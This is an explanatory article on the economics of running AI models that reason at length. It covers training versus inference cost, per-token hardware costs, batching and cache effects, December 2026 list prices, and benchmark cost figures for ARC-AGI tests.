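# Inference Costs and the Economics of AI Models That Reason at Length

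## What is paid once and what is paid at every use?

Inference cost is the cost of running an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its developer has built, or trained, it. The developer pays for training once, however many questions the model later answers, but pays for inference with every question. The chatbots of the early 2020s gave short answers that each cost little. Since September 2024, when the American company OpenAI announced its o1 model, developers have also offered models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One hard request to such a model can take many times as much computing as a short reply.

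### Models, tokens and reasoning

A model here is a computer program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as the numerical components that a model learns from data and that determine how it processes an input. Large models have a great many parameters. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released for download in October 2026, has 1 trillion, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

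Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Developers usually meter and price the use of a model by the token.

Training is the computation that sets the parameters. In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters each time the model's output is wrong. Bengio and colleagues say this process takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the model and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. They put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, including data and specialised labour as well as computing.

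Inference is running the model after training. When someone asks for a travel plan, the model generates an itinerary using the parameters set during training, without changing them.

A reasoning model writes intermediate steps during inference, called a "chain of thought", before it commits to an answer. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, and then has to explain away the fact that sugar is white. A reasoning model works through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, notices that being up high has little to do with pencils or candles, and settles on the coffee bean. This is a single example chosen to make the point, and Bengio and colleagues also note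 that chains of thought can be irrelevant or repetitive. The extra text takes computing to produce whether or not it is useful. Training a model to reason well also takes extra computing, so reasoning raises both the one-time cost of training and the cost of each use.

The customer pays for the model's reasoning as well as its answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, explains that the company's models produce reasoning tokens, which OpenAI bills as output although customers cannot read them in raw form. A request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, depending on the problem. In one sample record from the guide, a question of 75 tokens led to 1,186 tokens of output, of which 1,024 were reasoning. The visible answer took up the other 162, about a seventh of the output billed. If the model reaches its token limit while still reasoning,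 the customer may pay without receiving a visible answer. Customers can adjust the amount of reasoning, for some models on a scale from "none" to "xhigh", so they partly control the cost of each use.

### Fixed, variable, marginal and average cost

Economists call a cost fixed if it does not change with the number of uses and variable if it rises with the number of uses. Marginal cost is the cost of one more use, and average cost is the total cost divided by the number of uses.

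*Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, a 2026 essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, explains the terms with a factory that makes widgets. The land and machines are fixed costs, which the owner must pay before making the first widget and which stay the same however many are made. Raw material is a marginal cost, paid again for each widget. Suppose the factory cost $1,000 and each widget costs $10 to make. The owner will keep making widgets at any price above $10, even if the business never earns back the $1,000, because each sale brings in more than the widget cost to make. Below $10, each sale adds to the loss. Marginal cost is therefore the minimum price, at least for a firm that does not want to subsidise its customers indefinitely.

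For an AI model, let F be the cost of training, Q the number of uses and c the cost of one use. Total cost is F + cQ, and dividing by Q gives

average cost per use = F/Q + c

The first term shrinks as the number of uses grows, because more uses share the same training bill, while the second term stays the same. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the table compares a version that costs one cent per use with one that costs fifty cents because it thinks longer.

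| Uses (Q) | Training cost per use (F/Q) | Average cost if c = $0.01 | Average cost if c = $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.00 | $1.01 | $1.50 |
| 10 billion | $0.10 | $0.11 | $0.60 |
| 100 billion | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.51 |
| 1 trillion | $0.001 | $0.011 | $0.501 |

In the cheap version, going from 1 billion uses to 100 billion cuts the average cost per use from $1.01 to $0.02. In the expensive version, the same growth cuts it from $1.50 to $0.51, and further growth cannot bring it below $0.50. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), an article from a research group that tracks trends in AI, notes that inference costs, unlike training costs, are not amortised by serving more users.

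The balance between training and running costs also determines which savings are worth having. At 100 billion uses, the cheap version has cost $2 billion, half of it for training. The expensive version has cost $51 billion, about 2 per cent of it for training. Halving the training cost would save half a cent per use for either version. Halving the running cost would save half a cent per use for the cheap version and 25 cents for the expensive one.

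The formula simplifies in two ways. It treats F as a one-time cost, although developers keep training new models and so pay for training repeatedly over several years. It also uses a single average, c, for requests whose costs vary widely. If one use in ten costs $0.50 and the other nine cost $0.01 each, c is about six cents, and the one expensive request accounts for about 85 per cent of it. A developer's running costs can therefore climb steeply even though most of its users are still asking short questions.

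### Counting the computing

Dollar figures depend on chip prices, electricity and contracts that companies mostly keep private. The amount of arithmetic involved is easier to estimate, and researchers use two rules of thumb for it. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens in the training data:

training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

inference ≈ 2 × N operations per token

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. The 2 counts the one multiplication and one addition that each active parameter takes part in when a token passes through the model, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Training needs both this forward pass and a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) puts the backward pass at about twice the computation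 of the forward pass. That adds 4 operations to the 2, making 6 for every parameter and every training token.

The European Commission's guidelines for AI developers contain a small worked case, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces: a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens used 7.5 × 10²² operations. Six times the one times the other gives the same number. (The Commission may well have used the rule itself, so this is an illustration of it more than a test.)

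Many of today's largest models are "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each token passes through only a few of the many blocks of parameters, called experts. For these models, N should count only the parameters active for a given token. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a paper that estimates the emissions from training, counts them this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, describes V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and a pre-training run of 33 trillion tokens. The rule then gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 98 billion operations for each token at inference. Using the full 1.6 trillion parameters would overstate both by a factor of about 33.

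A model's parameter count can also understate how much computing it does. Some experimental "looped" models, for example, send each token through the same layers several times. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a study of how to train such models, counts the parameters applied to each token, including repeats. One of its looped models, run three times over, needs as much computing per token as a conventional model that stores 2.7 times as many parameters. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the cost of running a model unless one also knows how much of the model each token uses and how many times.

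Dividing the first rule by the second cancels N and leaves 3 × D, so inference has used as much arithmetic as pre-training once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For V4-Pro, that is 99 trillion tokens. The number of answers this covers depends almost entirely on how long the model reasons. Ignoring the tokens in the questions, it is about 610 billion answers if each has 162 tokens, the length of the visible answer in OpenAI's sample record. Adding that record's 1,024 reasoning tokens to every answer reduces the number to about 83 billion. At 20,000 tokens an answer, which is within the range OpenAI gives, it is about 5 billion.

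These operation counts do not translate directly into money, since a chip may spend much of its time on things other than arithmetic when it produces a token. The rules also leave out most of the work of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. That was a fair simplification in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues worked with stretches of 1,024 tokens and the GPT-3 paper put attention at under 10 per cent of the total for the models it covered. It is less fair now that DeepSeek-AI has built V4 to handle a million tokens at a time. DeepSeek-AI describes attention as the dominant computational bottleneck at extreme lengths, so the 2N rule will tend to understate the computation that very long reasoning requires.

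### How this differs from ordinary software

Once a company has written a word processor, each additional copy costs it almost nothing, so c in the formula is close to zero. With enough customers, the average cost approaches zero as well. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, observes that selling language models has been similar, with a large upfront expense and comparatively low marginal costs per customer. The firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost, so this kind of industry tends to end up with only a handful of firms. Ord argues that this structure would change, and smaller firms might be able to compete, if developers put their next hundredfold increase in computing into answering requests instead of pre-training.

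A Stratechery essay argues that what has changed is better described as opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, than as marginal cost. It points out that a company with AI chips will run them at full capacity whatever happens, and that their electricity costs a fraction of what the chips did. An extra answer therefore adds hardly anything to the company's bills, but it uses chip time that could have gone to something else. The essay gives the example of Microsoft, whose finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that its cloud business would have grown faster if it had received all of the company's newest chips, but Microsoft had kept some for its own products and research.

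This seems right about companies that own chips, but it changes less than it might appear to. While chips are scarce, an answer that needs fifty times the chip time displaces fifty times as much other work, so c still exists and is still proportional to the length of the reasoning. A customer who pays by the token faces an ordinary marginal cost either way. The distinction would matter if chips became plentiful, because c for their owners would then fall towards the price of electricity. Stratechery expects that to happen eventually, but calls the prospect "further away than ever".

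An employer choosing between a model and a person compares the cost of one more use with a wage. Ord raises the possibility that the first AI systems to match human workers will cost more to run than the equivalent human labour. If the cost per use stays high however many users there are, would people keep jobs that AI does better, and what would those jobs pay?

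## What does it cost to produce one token?

The cost of a token depends largely on how many users share each fetch of the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 billion operations for each token, by the rule of two operations per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, can do up to 2,000 trillion operations a second on one-byte numbers, enough arithmetic for about 14,000 tokens a second. But when the chip serves a single user, it produces fewer than 50 tokens a second, because it spends nearly all of its time fetching parameters.

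### From prompt to answer

When a request arrives, the chip first processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. Because the whole prompt is available at the start, the chip can run all of its tokens through the model in parallel. It loads a block of the model's parameters, or weights, applies it to every token in the prompt, and moves on to the next block. A prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 280 trillion operations, or about 0.14 seconds at the H100's full rated speed. Loading the weights once takes about 0.02 seconds, and the chip can do most of that while it calculates, so the arithmetic determines how long prefill takes.

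Prefill also creates the KV cache in the chip's memory. In each layer of the model, the attention mechanism turns every token into a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the model uses to find and use relevant earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The chip stores these lists in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the whole conversation every time it adds a token. The cache grows with each token of the prompt, the model's reasoning and the visible answer.

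In the next stage, decoding, the model writes its output one token at a time. It cannot start on a token before it has chosen the previous one, which is part of the input. For each new token, the chip has to read all the weights again, along with the KV cache for that conversation. It cannot keep the weights next to its arithmetic units because the fast memory there is too small. According to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), the H100 has 80 GB of main memory but only about 50 MB of this fast memory.

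The 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB at one byte per parameter. The H100 can read at most 3.3 TB a second from its main memory, so one pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, or 47 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds, about a three-hundredth as long, so the bottleneck is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read from its memory. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, 21 milliseconds of its time costs about $0.000018, or $18 per million tokens.

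Few operators would run a chip for one user at a time. Once the chip has loaded a block of weights, it can apply them to the next token of many conversations, which together make up a batch. With 64 users in the batch, the cost falls to about $0.28 per million tokens, ignoring the cache. Each user still gets 47 tokens a second, because the arithmetic for all 64 takes only 4.5 milliseconds, and the chip can do it during the 21 milliseconds it spends reading the weights.

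This free sharing runs out when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. In the simplest version of Erdil's model, that happens at a batch size of

b* = p × C / (2 × B)

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the chip's operations per second and B its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. For the H100 it comes to about 300 users, whatever the size of the model. A larger batch would slow everyone down without making a token any cheaper.

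The $3 rental price used as an illustration is close to the market price. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the implied price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. At that price, a million tokens cost $17.38 when the chip serves one user and $0.27 when it serves 64 at once. *AI Cloud pricing*, from the chip-rental company Nebius, lists the H100 at $4.50 an hour on demand, which raises those costs to $26.52 and $0.41. Advertised prices seem to be higher than what most customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October with a median advertised price of $3.53, though the two figures come from different data. Renting at a high price might raise an operator's cost per token by half, but failing to fill the batch could make it dozens of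 times higher.

These calculations assume that the memory runs at its rated speed. Erdil assumes that chips sustain about three-quarters of that speed in practice, which would raise the costs by a third. Newer chips are faster but more expensive. EconoTimes puts the price of Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour, so it must produce more than three times as many tokens per hour as an H100 to cost less per token.

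### What long conversations add

Users can share the weights, but each conversation has its own cache. If W is the size of the weights, b the number of users in the batch and K the size of one user's cache, then while memory bandwidth is the bottleneck

cost per token = (chip price per second / memory bandwidth) × (W/b + K)

This has the same form as average cost, F/Q + c. Adding users to a batch spreads W across more of them, just as more uses spread out the cost of training, but a larger batch does not reduce K.

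Suppose that each token adds 300 KB to the cache, a little less than Erdil's figure for Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model from 2024. At $2.95 an hour, the 70-billion-parameter model then has these costs per million output tokens:

| Tokens in each conversation so far | Cache per user | Cost with 1 user | Cost with 64 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache ignored | – | $17.38 | $0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 GB | $17.46 | $0.35 |
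| 10,000 | 3 GB | $18.13 | $1.02 |
| 100,000 | 30 GB | $24.83 | $7.72 |

At 100,000 tokens, the batch of 64 reduces the cost by a factor of about three instead of 64, and even an unlimited batch could not bring it below $7.45.

The cache also takes up memory. On a single H100, the weights leave 10 GB free, enough for about 33,000 tokens of cache, or about 520 for each of 64 users. That is less than half the length of the sample record in OpenAI's guide, which has 1,186 tokens of output. Operators therefore spread a model over several chips. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which leaves room for 64 conversations of nearly 30,000 tokens but only 19 of 100,000. Long conversations raise the cost of a token because the chips must read more cache for each one and fewer conversations can share the weights.

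Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2 with a context of 100,000 tokens. Each new token requires 36 GB of cache reads, so with more than about seven users the chips spend longer reading caches than the model's 244 GB of weights. The cache reads alone cost $6.06 per million tokens at Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour, and would cost $8.94 at $2.95 an hour.

Developers can shrink the cache by changing the attention mechanism. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, stores a compressed version of the keys and values that takes up about 60 KB per token, a sixth as much as Mistral Large 2 uses. The compression adds arithmetic to attention, and Erdil finds that arithmetic can become the bottleneck for such models at around ten thousand tokens of context. Compression is still usually worthwhile when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data loads from memory.

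Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches before the cost of reading the weights becomes small, which favours operators with a lot of traffic. For a lone user, the chips need to read only the few experts that each token uses, but in a batch different users' tokens go to different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, then by Erdil's formula a batch of 64 users will use about 87 per cent of the experts at every step. The chips then read most of the model, although the arithmetic for each token still depends on the active parameters.

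### Paying for speed

A large batch lowers the cost of each token, but users also care how quickly tokens arrive. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, which summarises Erdil's work, says that 10 tokens a second, roughly human reading speed, used to be fast enough. At that rate, a model that reasons for 20,000 tokens would take more than half an hour to begin its visible answer, compared with about seven minutes at 47 tokens a second.

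An operator can speed up decoding by dividing the weights among more chips, which read their shares simultaneously. The chips must then combine their partial results before the model can continue. Erdil assumes four such exchanges in every layer, each with a delay of at least 6.8 microseconds on H100s, however little data the chips exchange. In a model with 80 layers, these delays add up to about 2.2 milliseconds per token. The delays also grow with the number of chips, so beyond a certain point, adding chips slows decoding.

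Erdil built a mathematical model of this trade-off. Its inputs are the design of the language model, the length of the context, and the speed, memory and rental price of the chips. For any given batch size and number of chips, it estimates

time per token = communication time + the larger of memory time and arithmetic time

where communication time includes both the fixed delays and the time it takes to send the data. The model then searches through possible arrangements for the cheapest way to reach each speed. Plotted together, the results form a curve, with large batches and slow, cheap tokens at one end and small batches and fast, expensive tokens at the other. The curve stops at a maximum speed that no amount of money can exceed on those chips.

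For Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta stored at one byte per parameter, Erdil puts the maximum speed at 189 tokens a second per user on 24 chips. A more economical arrangement uses seven chips to serve 136 users at 107 tokens a second each. This costs $0.27 per million tokens if each chip costs $2 an hour, or about $0.40 at $2.95 an hour. Llama 3.1 405B runs at 61 tokens a second and costs $1.31 per million tokens. As a rough rule, speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model four times as large runs about half as fast. Doubling the memory bandwidth increases the maximum speed for short contexts by only about a quarter, because communication delays take up so much of the time. Without those delays, Erdil calculates, operators could quadruple the speed each time they doubled the cost per token.

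To identify the economical arrangements, Erdil assumed that a token's value to customers rises with some power of the speed at which it arrives. A power of about 3 best matched what companies were offering in 2024. (The caption to the resulting table gives 4.) Erdil derived the curves from the hardware, without fitting them to market data, but relied on market data to choose a point on each curve. The language models in these examples all date from 2024 or earlier, so their dollar figures are out of date. The method should still work for newer models and chips if their specifications are known.

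Both of Erdil's Llama figures assume speculative decoding, which partly avoids the need to generate tokens one at a time. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. If the large model gives a drafted token probability p and the small model gave it q, the system keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from a corrected distribution. The output follows the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone, so quality doesn't drop.

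If each drafted token has an 80 per cent chance of acceptance, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens on average per pass through the large model's weights. Erdil estimates that, at the same cost per token, drafting doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B and raises that of Llama 3 70B by 66 per cent. The gain looks smaller in the specific setups Erdil lists for the 70B model, which go from 69 to 95 tokens a second at almost the same cost. The technique uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, so it should help much less when an operator already runs batches large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

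### What customers pay

The sums so far estimate cost, meaning what an operator spends on chip time. The price a customer pays also has to cover other expenses, such as research, staff and idle chips, and any profit. The table gives list prices in early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens. They come from the price lists of OpenAI and Google and from *Pricing*, the price list of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. "Cached input" is text that the developer has already processed and stored for reuse.

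| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (until 31 December) | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |

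Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every model here. That is roughly what one would expect from the hardware, since Erdil estimates that chips do three to five times as much arithmetic per second in prefill as in decoding when contexts are short. Providers still choose the exact ratio, and Google charges over eight times as much for output as for input on another of its models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

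Prices also vary with how long the customer is willing to wait. All three developers halve the price for customers who accept slower processing, which lets them fill large batches at convenient times. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* also has a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. If every customer valued speed as Erdil's exponent of 3 implies, tokens that came 2.5 times as fast would be worth more than 15 times as much, and nobody would choose the standard service. Customers probably differ a great deal in how much they value speed. A programmer watching the screen may pay extra for it, while a company processing documents overnight has no use for it.

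The gap between cost and price is easiest to see with long contexts. Each output token costs more to produce when the model has to read a longer cache, yet on most of its current models Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. Claude Haiku 5.5 is an exception and becomes five times as expensive when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. OpenAI charges twice its usual rate for input and 1.5 times its usual rate for output once a request counts as long. A flat rate may mean that short requests help to pay for long ones, or that the developer has made its cache very small, but it is impossible to tell which from the price list alone.

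No one can calculate a profit margin from the gap between $0.27 for the 70-billion-parameter model and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2 without knowing how large Fable is, what chips it runs on and how many users share them. Prices are probably closer to cost for models that any company can download and serve. Erdil found that in 2024, companies serving Meta's Llama 3 models appeared to charge less than twice what they would have paid to rent the chips.

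In an example from Anthropic's price list, an hour-long coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens, which cost $0.20, and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.30. Running the session adds $0.08, for a total of $0.58. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to about $0.43. Output tokens then account for about 70 per cent of the bill, although they make up less than a quarter of the tokens.

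## Why does a model that thinks longer cost more per use?

Providers charge for every token a model writes, including its reasoning, so a model that reasons at length before answering costs more per use. OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra is $50 per million output tokens, so a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents. If the model first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer costs $1.53, about 61 times as much.

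Models can write thousands of reasoning tokens to solve a hard problem. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The models' averages ranged from about 9,000 to 30,000 reasoning tokens per problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the averages ranged from about 3,600 to 13,000.

A longer chain of thought is one form of inference scaling, which means using more compute on each request to get better results from a model. A customer can also run the same request many times in parallel and pick the best result, or run the model as an agent, which takes an action, reads the result and acts again. The customer's cost grows differently with each of these methods.

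### One long chain

Let I be the number of tokens in the prompt, R the number of reasoning tokens and A the number in the visible answer, with p_in and p_out the prices of an input and an output token. Then

cost = p_in × I + p_out × (R + A)

When R is much larger than I and A, doubling R roughly doubles the bill. The operator's costs rise faster than that because the KV cache grows, although customers on a flat rate pay the same price for every token. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section, with 64 users sharing the chips, the 30,000th token costs about nine times as much to produce as the first.

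### Many attempts at once

If the customer runs n attempts and then chooses among them,

cost = n × (p_in × I + p_out × (R + A)) + S

where S is the cost of choosing. A majority vote costs almost nothing. Having another model score every attempt costs more, and running each candidate program against a set of tests falls somewhere in between.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports results for this method on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students. The model solved 74 per cent of the 2024 problems with one attempt each. Taking a majority vote among 64 attempts raised that to 83 per cent, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 per cent. At $1.53 an attempt, 64 attempts would cost about $98 per problem and 1,000 would cost about $1,525.

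How much the extra attempts help depends on how well the system can recognise a good one. If each attempt independently has a chance q of being right, the chance that at least one of n is right is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being correct, 100 attempts include a correct answer 63 per cent of the time and 300 attempts 95 per cent of the time. That is little use to a customer who can't tell which answer is correct, and a majority vote will usually miss an answer that only 1 per cent of attempts reach. On GPQA Diamond, voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3 to only 78.0 per cent. Selection also mattered in programming. OpenAI had a version of o1 attempt the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It scored 213 points when the system selected which programs to submit, and would have averaged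 156 if it had submitted at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, above the threshold for a gold medal, because the competition's grading identified the programs that worked.

### An agent that rereads its own work

An agent usually works in a loop. The model reads the conversation so far, writes its next action (a command to run, say), receives the result and starts again with a slightly longer conversation. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, give the input at any step as the original prompt plus everything the agent has kept from earlier steps. If the prompt has I tokens and each of n steps adds g more, then over the whole job

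tokens read = n × I + g × n × (n − 1) / 2

With 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each and a short prompt, the agent produces 200,000 new tokens but reads 9.9 million. Most of that is rereading, so the discount for cached input matters a lot. The table shows what the job would cost at December 2026 list prices for two models, assuming the model writes all the new tokens.

| | GPT-6 Astra, no caching | GPT-6 Astra, cached | Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | Claude Fable 5.2, cached |
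|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading 9.7 million old tokens | $97.02 | $9.70 | $77.62 | $1.94 |
| Reading 198,000 tokens for the first time | $1.98 | $1.98 | $1.58 | $1.58 |
| Writing 200,000 tokens | $10.00 | $10.00 | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Total | $109.00 | $21.68 | $87.20 | $11.52 |

Caching cuts the bill by 80 per cent for Astra and 87 per cent for Fable. These figures leave out any cache storage fee and OpenAI's surcharge on long requests, which could apply here because the conversation grows to nearly 200,000 tokens.

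Caching makes rereading cheaper, but the amount of rereading still grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that takes 200 steps reads 39.8 million tokens, about four times the 9.9 million in the example. To avoid this, developers have agents compress their history periodically. If the agent in the example replaced its history with a 10,000-token summary after every 25 steps, it would read about 3.2 million tokens, plus a little more for writing the summaries. Discarding reasoning after each step also helps. Wani and colleagues point out that hidden reasoning adds to the cost of the step that produced it, but adds to the cost of later steps only if the system keeps it in the conversation.

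A long history can also change how much the model thinks. When Rodionov and colleagues put a long passage of Shakespeare before each olympiad problem, the average reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy from 74.5 to 67.8 per cent. The models mostly cut the checking they would otherwise do after reaching a first answer. A cluttered history may therefore raise the cost of an agent's input and also make its work less careful.

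### Equal gains for equal multiples

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart of the model's AIME accuracy against the compute it used while answering. The points rise in something close to a straight line, but the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*, from the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, puts it plainly: accuracy rises linearly as compute rises exponentially. As a formula,

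accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase buys. If b is 10, going from 60 to 70 per cent takes ten times the compute, and going from 70 to 80 takes ten times as much again. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so nobody outside the company could work out b from the chart.

Repeated attempts at problems of varying difficulty can produce this pattern. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in 10 attempts, once in 100, once in 1,000 and once in 10,000, and a checker recognises any correct answer. By the formula for repeated attempts, 10 attempts per problem solve 19 per cent of the test, 100 solve 43 per cent, 1,000 solve 68 per cent and 10,000 solve 91 per cent. Each tenfold increase adds about a quarter of the test because it brings the next group of problems within reach. The curve flattens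 at both ends because the easiest problems need at least a few attempts and the score cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) describes the same S-shape in real experiments that just ran a model repeatedly, with a nearly straight section between about 20 and 80 per cent. A straight line on such a chart therefore doesn't show that a model reasons better than brute force would. The essay suggests looking at how a new model changes the whole curve. A shift to the left cuts the cost of every score by the same factor. A steeper slope is worth more, because each further gain then takes a smaller multiple of compute, and a higher plateau allows scores that the old model could not reach with any amount of compute.

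Logarithmic returns can still be worth paying for. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent halves the errors. A job that needs 20 correct steps in a row would succeed 12 per cent of the time at 90 per cent accuracy per step and 36 per cent of the time at 95 per cent, so a customer with such a job might be willing to pay ten times as much per step.

### What o3's puzzles cost

The best-known early demonstration came in December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this test shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) has these results for 100 puzzles that were not public:

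| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens for all 100 puzzles | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle, as later revised | $26 | $4,560 |

Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra money paid for more attempts of about the same length. Using 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 11.8 points, or a little over 5 points for each tenfold increase. OpenAI had trained this version on 75 per cent of the test's public training puzzles, which may explain part of its high starting score.

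The dollar figures were estimates, since OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3, and they changed considerably. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) recorded $6,677 for the low-compute run on 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive model. Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* put the low-compute run at around $200 a puzzle at that price, which would make a high-compute puzzle about $34,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize repriced the runs again, using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the figures in the table. The token counts stayed the same, so the ratio between the two runs is much more certain than either cost.

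### Costs and scores in 2026

Tests at different effort settings show what the same model gains from thinking longer. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* includes costs per puzzle for Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-1 and on the harder ARC-AGI-2:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
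| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | – | – |

Going from low to medium effort looks like good value on both tests, particularly ARC-AGI-2, where spending 42 per cent more raised the score by 9.5 points. On ARC-AGI-1, going from high to max effort more than doubled the cost and added half a point. Timeouts stopped the model from completing ARC-AGI-2 at max effort.

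Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, gained even less from its top setting. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and max effort, and 88.3 per cent at high and 90.4 per cent at max on ARC-AGI-2. On the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, max effort solved several that high effort missed but failed on three that high effort solved, so some of the difference between neighbouring settings is probably luck.

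More thinking also can't raise scores much on these tests, where scores are already close to the maximum. In ARC Prize's *Results*, nine entries from September to November 2026 tie at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. More thinking might still help on harder problems.

More thinking can make an agent's whole job cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost of a complete run at each effort level with two harnesses (the software that connects the model to the games). The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations.

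| Effort | Standard harness: score | Run cost | Provider's harness: score | Run cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

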